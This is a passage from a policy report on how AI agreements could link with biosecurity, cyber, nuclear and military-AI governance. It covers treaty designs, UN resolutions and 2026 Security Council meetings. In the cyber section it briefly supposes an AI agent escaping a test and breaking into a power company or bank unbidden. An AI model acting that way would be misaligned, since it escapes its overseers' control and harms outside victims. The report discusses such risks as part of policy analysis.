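Rules on accidents have a diplomatic advantage because a government can report an accident without accusing anyone of building a weapon. But the United States and China still disagree about who was to blame for Covid-19, and either could suspect that a clause on laboratory accidents was meant to reopen that argument. The access rule could also backfire, because a hobbyist who cannot get a certificate may switch to an open-weight model, which nobody supervises. Developers would have to make the certificate cheap and easy for careful users to get. General laboratory safety is better left to the World Health Organization and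 national regulators, since most laboratory accidents have nothing to do with AI.

### Issue linkage and the state that can block a deal

Combining AI and biosecurity could make an agreement easier to reach, even though a wider agenda usually takes longer to negotiate. Negotiators call this issue linkage. They discuss two subjects together so that a party can make concessions on one in exchange for gains on the other.

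Suppose state A worries about AI models made in state B, whose developers would have to pay for testing under an AI agreement. State B worries about DNA sold by suppliers in state A, who would have to pay for screening under a biosecurity agreement. The AI agreement is worth +3 to A and −1 to B, and the biosecurity agreement is worth −1 to A and +3 to B. Each state signs only if it gains. State C, which has a young biotechnology industry and no frontier AI developer, joins the talks later.

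| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deal | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Biosecurity deal | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | −1 |

If only states A and B negotiate and each deal is offered separately, B rejects the AI deal and A rejects the biosecurity deal. Combining the deals gives each state a gain of 2, so both sign. If a third state, C, joins and the talks require consensus, C blocks the package because it would lose 1.

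A and B could pay C to agree. If each gives up 0.6, for instance by funding screening software for C's suppliers, C ends with +0.2 and A and B keep 1.4 each. But C may hold out for more, because A and B would still come out ahead if they paid almost all of their combined gain of 4. A and B could also go ahead without C, but that would not work if attackers could order from C's suppliers. If such orders cut B's gain from the biosecurity deal from 3 to 1, B's total would fall to zero and it would have no reason to sign.

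Real negotiators do not know these numbers, and governments have reasons to exaggerate their losses. Linked deals can also fail together, since A might stop testing models if B complained about A's screening. The Biological Weapons Convention's working group is already having trouble with seven linked subjects. Linkage is most promising when a few states have clearly opposite priorities, and the United States and China have not yet shown that they do.

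### Four ways to design the agreement

Governments could leave biology out of an AI agreement, include it only in tests of AI models, add an annex on biosecurity, or assign the two subjects to separate bodies that must inform each other.

| Design | Speed | Membership | Expertise | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | Fastest, with one industry to regulate | States with AI developers, and the developers | Computing and AI testing | Biological abilities may go untested; DNA orders and laboratories |
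| AI with biological testing | Nearly as fast | The same | AI institutes need biologists, some with security clearance | Open-weight models from non-members; DNA orders and laboratories |
| AI agreement with a biosecurity annex | The AI part can start first; the annex takes longer | Must add countries with DNA suppliers | Needs specialists in both fields | Suppliers outside the annex; state weapons programmes |
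| Separate bodies with formal liaison | Liaison is quick to arrange; new biological rules are slow | Each body keeps its own members | Strongest in each field | Any danger that neither body has power to act on |

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is close to the first design. They list misuse among the dangers of superintelligence, but propose to address it by limiting AI training and tracking chips. If these measures worked, future models would not gain more dangerous biological abilities. They would not affect models that people had already downloaded or smaller biological tools below the training limit.

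Adding biological tests to an AI agreement would take little extra time, because the Paris signatories have already promised to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, and leading companies already test for it. Members would mainly have to agree on whose abilities a test should measure and what result should trigger stronger safeguards.

Each design would respond differently to someone who uses an open-weight model to plan an attack and then orders DNA from a careless supplier abroad. Biological testing might have led the developer to withhold the weights, if the developer was a member, but testing cannot stop the order once the weights are published. An annex could stop the order if the supplier's country had accepted it. Separate bodies could warn each other about the model, but the supplier would still ship the DNA unless another rule required screening.

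An annex need not slow down the main agreement if states can join the two parts separately. Under the international convention on pollution from ships, for example, every member must accept the rules on oil and bulk chemicals but can choose whether to accept the annexes on sewage and garbage. In the invented example, state C could join only the AI part. C would then have no reason to block the package, but its suppliers would remain unscreened, so the others would still want to offer it help with screening.

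The annex should also be short. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' biosecurity plan covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience, and an annex that broad would amount to a second health treaty. Synthesis screening is the best subject to start with, because it backs up the safeguards on AI models, puts only a modest burden on medicine and does not require inspectors in laboratories. DNA suppliers could sign alongside their governments, as AI companies did in Paris.

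Liaison suits most of the remaining subjects, including state weapons programmes and laboratory safety. So far, people working on AI and biosecurity have mostly met informally. The RAND workshop took place alongside the Paris summit of February 2025. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting at Asilomar, California, in April 2026, where more than 100 experts discussed AI alongside nuclear and biological weapons. Under formal liaison, an AI institute that found a model giving dangerous biological help would have to inform a named biosecurity contact within a fixed time, and biologists would have to tell the institutes which new abilities to test for.

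AI institutes could work with biosecurity bodies much as health agencies already work with each other. Since 2006 the WHO and the international organisations for agriculture and animal health have run a joint early warning system for diseases that can pass between animals and people. The scientific advisers proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention would be natural partners for the AI institutes, but they will exist only if the Convention's members approve them. Until then, the institutes could appoint contacts in national health and biosecurity agencies without a new treaty.

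## Cyber, nuclear and military uses of AI

Governments that consider adding biosecurity to an AI agreement also have to decide whether it should cover cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and military uses of AI. They already treat cyberattacks as one of the main dangers of frontier AI. Their AI agreements only partly cover nuclear weapons and leave military uses almost entirely to other talks.

### Why cyber security is already included

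In the Government of the Netherlands' version of the text, the Paris signatories named cyber misuse in their clause on testing and serious cyber incidents in their clause on reporting. Cyber is the only field that appears in both clauses, partly because the AI incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 were mostly computer break-ins.

A model's hacking ability is also easier to test than most other dangerous abilities. A hacking puzzle usually contains a hidden password or file, so software can immediately check whether an agent has found it, and testers don't need a laboratory or a security clearance. AI companies have their own reason to worry about hacking, because a thief who breaks into their networks could steal a model's weights. Even the US government, which rejects global rules for AI, has set up voluntary tests of how well new models can hack.

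A separate UN process deals with what states may do to one another's networks. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, and the General Assembly then called on all UN members to follow them. Under these norms a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber operations. It should also respond when a country under attack asks for help. A working group open to all UN members continued the talks from 2021 to 2025 and agreed to hand over its work to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Members have also set up a directory of official contacts so that a government under cyberattack can quickly reach the right person in another government.

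If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Brazilian power company, the UN norm on territory would hardly apply at first, because the US government would not know about the intrusion. Once Brazil complained, the US would know, and Brazil could cite the norm on requests for help. The UN norms are therefore more useful after an intrusion than before it. AI agreements are more useful beforehand, because developers promise to be able to shut their models down, but the signatories have not said which official should receive a warning. The Paris signatories could use the UN directory to send warnings about AI incidents, which would also reach many countries that have not signed the Call.

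Criminal law covers only some of these cases. The UN's convention on cybercrime opened for signature in 2025, as Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes. Members must make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission, but only when it is done intentionally. The convention would therefore cover misuse, such as a gang telling a model to rob a bank, but probably not most cases of loss of control, such as a developer's agent breaking into the bank without anyone wanting it to.

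Merging the two sets of talks completely would be a mistake. States spy on each other through computer networks, and the UN norms do not forbid it. An AI agreement that banned every intrusion using AI would bind the signatories' own intelligence agencies, so several governments would refuse to sign. The Paris signatories promised to reduce "dangerous misuse" without saying whether this includes misuse of models by governments. This vagueness probably made it easier to sign for France and Britain, which both have offensive cyber forces.

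Criminals and runaway AI agents are a more promising subject because they threaten everyone. R. David Edelman has taken part in unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, he discusses the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks.

### Two different nuclear dangers

When negotiators list CBRN risks, the nuclear risk they mean is that a model could help someone build a weapon. AI agreements therefore cover it as they cover biological misuse, through tests and safeguards. Companies can't write the tests alone, because much of the knowledge needed is secret. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The danger is smaller than in biology, because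 no model can supply the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs.

The other danger is that a nuclear-armed state relies on AI in the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to its forces. None of the major declarations on frontier AI deals with this. The best-known promise came from a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but this was the first time China had joined the United States in making one. The promise is a sentence in each government's account of the meeting, with no definitions and no means of checking it.

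It also covers only the final decision, which people can make badly if machines give them false information. In September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Human control helped that night only because Petrov doubted the computer. An officer who had watched an AI system give correct warnings for years might find it harder to doubt.

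The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that in December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not vote against it.

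The American, British and French votes seem odd given what those governments had promised in 2022. One plausible explanation is that the Assembly's demand was wider, covering whole systems and not just the decision to fire. The three governments may want to use AI to sort satellite data or keep communications working. A human oversight requirement would still allow these uses, but it would put the governments under pressure to explain how the oversight worked, in a field where they disclose very little.

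Statements since then have come mainly from people and countries that do not control nuclear weapons. On 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that putting AI into nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe", Xinhua reports. Ten days later the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal that included early warning systems. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that almost 150 countries, including observers, attended their conference, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it.

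The United States and China have moved a little closer on military questions. Besides the November understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, they agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). During a false alarm, a working communication line between the two militaries might help more than a general promise about human control.

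Adding nuclear command to a frontier AI agreement would bring few benefits. AI security institutes could not test software that governments keep secret, and companies could promise only not to supply it. The agreement would also need to include Russia, which has had little part in recent AI agreements, and negotiators could be drawn into old arguments about disarmament. The nuclear powers could still repeat the Lima sentence in an AI text while conceding almost nothing, and it would be useful to learn whether Russia would join them. Rules on early warning are better left to the nuclear powers.

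### Why civilian rules exempt armed forces

Most AI laws and treaties leave out defence and national security. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign.

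The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence, which the organisation's 1949 founding statute excludes from all its work. Members also do not have to apply the convention to national security activities, such as the work of intelligence agencies, but these activities must still respect international law and the country's own democratic institutions. A spy agency that uses AI to monitor journalists is therefore still subject to human rights treaties, but nobody can use this convention to ask how it tested the software.

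The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so the AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The exclusion doesn't apply to systems that also have civilian uses. A company that sells one general-purpose model to both hospitals and an army still has to meet the Act's duties for that model, but a special version built only for the army falls outside the Act.

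UN members also limited the organization's newest AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, to non-military uses when the General Assembly created them. Guterres nevertheless spoke about AI on the battlefield at the first Dialogue in July 2026, and called for worldwide controls as chips designed for civilian use move into weapons, according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026).

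### Autonomous weapons and responsible military AI

An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts incendiary bombs, blinding lasers and other arms. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to write elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready in September 2025 to negotiate from this draft, and more than 70 were ready a year later.

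On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus in the expert group, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreed text defines autonomous weapons, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A definition matters because many existing weapons, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles, already choose targets by themselves once switched on.

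At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November, a group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed unsuccessfully for a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an agreement, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) puts more of the blame for this softened result on Russia.

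The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The Red Cross has the better argument, because the two governments that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block it again in 2028. But the experts' task is now more definite, since they must draft an instrument and not just its elements.

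Talks on other military uses of AI, such as planning, intelligence and choosing targets for human approval, take place elsewhere. The most regular of these talks are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI that year.

| Talks | Who takes part | Latest result |
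|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states, deciding by consensus | November 2026: two more years of drafting, with no decision on a treaty |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | All UN members | December 2025: 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI | All UN members | December 2025: 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions |
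| REAIM summits | 85 countries attended the summit in Spain in February 2026 | 35 signed a non-binding declaration, but not the United States or China |
| American political declaration of 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Voluntary principles, with no system for checking them |

The resolution on military AI only arranged informal discussions in Geneva, yet the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. According to the United Nations record, the same five countries and Belarus voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained.

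The American position has changed most. When the Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, the United States was not among the five states that opposed the resolution or the eight that abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. India voted against it that year but was not among the opponents in December 2025. Overall support has changed little. In the committee, 164 states voted in favour in 2023 and 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and 163 did in 2026, according to its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Another resolution passed by a large majority would not change much, because the states that develop the most advanced weapons can ignore it.

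Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus forum and write one among themselves, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and several members decided to leave after Russia's invasion of Ukraine because they feared for their own borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, especially since both sides in that war are trying to make drones that keep working when jamming cuts off their pilots.

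### The Security Council meetings of September and November 2026

The Security Council is the only forum that could put civilian and military AI under the same rules, because it can bind every UN member. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, and the Stimson Center notes that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

France convened the meeting of 23 September, and three company leaders addressed it: Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", AsiaOne reports. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were admitting that governments could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster. China urged other countries to promote open-source models.

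Companies and diplomats talked mainly about losing control of very capable models, but they also discussed war at length that week. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the General Assembly that AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield. Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, said in an email quoted by AsiaOne that a Russian drone, seemingly using AI, had chosen its own target in August and killed three Ukrainians. Outsiders would find this hard to confirm because a drone that chooses its own target can look just like one with a pilot.

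Guterres addressed the Council again on 24 November, in an open debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. Besides his nuclear warning, he said current wars had become testing grounds for AI-assisted targeting, and that armed groups as well as states could now use such tools. He also said the blurring line between civilian and military technology made it harder to establish who was accountable. Xinhua quotes him as saying that the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants had earned public trust because governments held them to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard.

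He repeated his call for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons three days after the Geneva conference had declined to start them. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that he had told the Council a year earlier that he wanted such a treaty by 2026. Neither AsiaOne nor Xinhua reports that the Council decided anything at the two meetings in 2026. A binding resolution is unlikely while the United States rejects global governance and Russia votes against even informal exchanges on military AI. The Council might more easily agree on measures against non-state actors, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540.

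### Would states sign without an exemption?

Supporters of military exemptions say that states would otherwise refuse to sign. The evidence mostly supports this. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in Spain accepted unenforceable military principles, while the United States signed the Council of Europe's binding convention, which excludes defence. Defence ministries would also have to accept an AI agreement without an exemption, and they would want to know whether foreign evaluators could see their targeting software.

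But states have accepted strict limits on their armed forces when the limits concerned one type of weapon and applied to rivals too. Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors enter military sites. So although governments reject broad rules on military uses of AI, they might accept a few specific ones.

Critics of the exemptions worry that the most capable systems could end up outside the rules. Armed forces already buy frontier models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A military version of a model may have fewer safeguards than the public one and access to more dangerous tools, and soldiers under time pressure may be less likely to check what it does. If it behaves in ways its operators did not intend, the consequences could be worse than in civilian use and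 could reach countries that had no part in the conflict.

The harm done by a military exemption depends on what the agreement limits. If governments agree only to test models before public release, an exemption does little harm, because the developer usually trains the same underlying model for all its customers. But a treaty that limits training can't work if military sites are exempt from inspection. The forbidden run of 10^26 operations described earlier needs about 32,000 chips. If inspectors may not enter military data centres, a government could put the chips in one of them, and counting every civilian chip would not reveal the violation.

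Nuclear safeguards contain a similar gap, which lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine. The gap did little harm for decades because such states did not build nuclear submarines. But armed forces would use an exemption for military AI as soon as it took effect.

The best compromise is to exempt certain uses but not models or data centres. Developers would have to test a model, secure its weights and report dangerous behaviour whoever bought it, while each state could keep its operations and targeting secret. Governments could add a general duty for the exempt uses. The convention on pollution from ships exempts warships from its detailed rules but requires their governments to make sure they comply as far as is reasonable and practicable. A similar clause for AI might require armed forces to keep a working off switch and to contain their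 systems during tests. Outsiders could rarely check compliance, but officers and officials would have a written standard to refer to.

This compromise would not cover a government that trained a frontier model itself. If a state took over a leading developer or moved its work into a classified programme, that developer would no longer take part in an agreement among companies, and only an agreement between states could cover its work.

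### How the three domains compare with biology

Joining another domain to an AI agreement makes most sense where existing forums cannot reach private companies and those companies can take useful precautions.

| Domain | Existing forum | Is inspection possible? | Private actors involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Biological Weapons Convention and World Health Organization, neither with powers to inspect laboratories in general | Poor for weapons programmes, but governments can check whether DNA suppliers screen orders | DNA suppliers, private laboratories, AI developers |
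| Cyber | UN talks on state conduct, and a convention on cybercrime | Poor for states' hacking tools, though logs help after an attack | Software, cloud and security companies, AI developers, many of the victims |
| Nuclear | International Atomic Energy Agency for materials, but no permanent forum for AI in command systems | Good for plutonium and uranium, very poor for command software | Few, mainly reactor operators and defence contractors |
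| Military AI | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, REAIM summits, General Assembly | Poor, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous | Arms manufacturers, and AI developers that sell to armed forces |

Biosecurity resembles cyber security more than it does nuclear or military uses of AI. In both fields, private companies see much of the evidence of misuse, small groups can do serious harm, and rival governments have reason to fear the same attackers. The main difference is that a hacker can download everything needed for an attack, so governments have no point of control in cyber security comparable to the screening of DNA synthesis orders.
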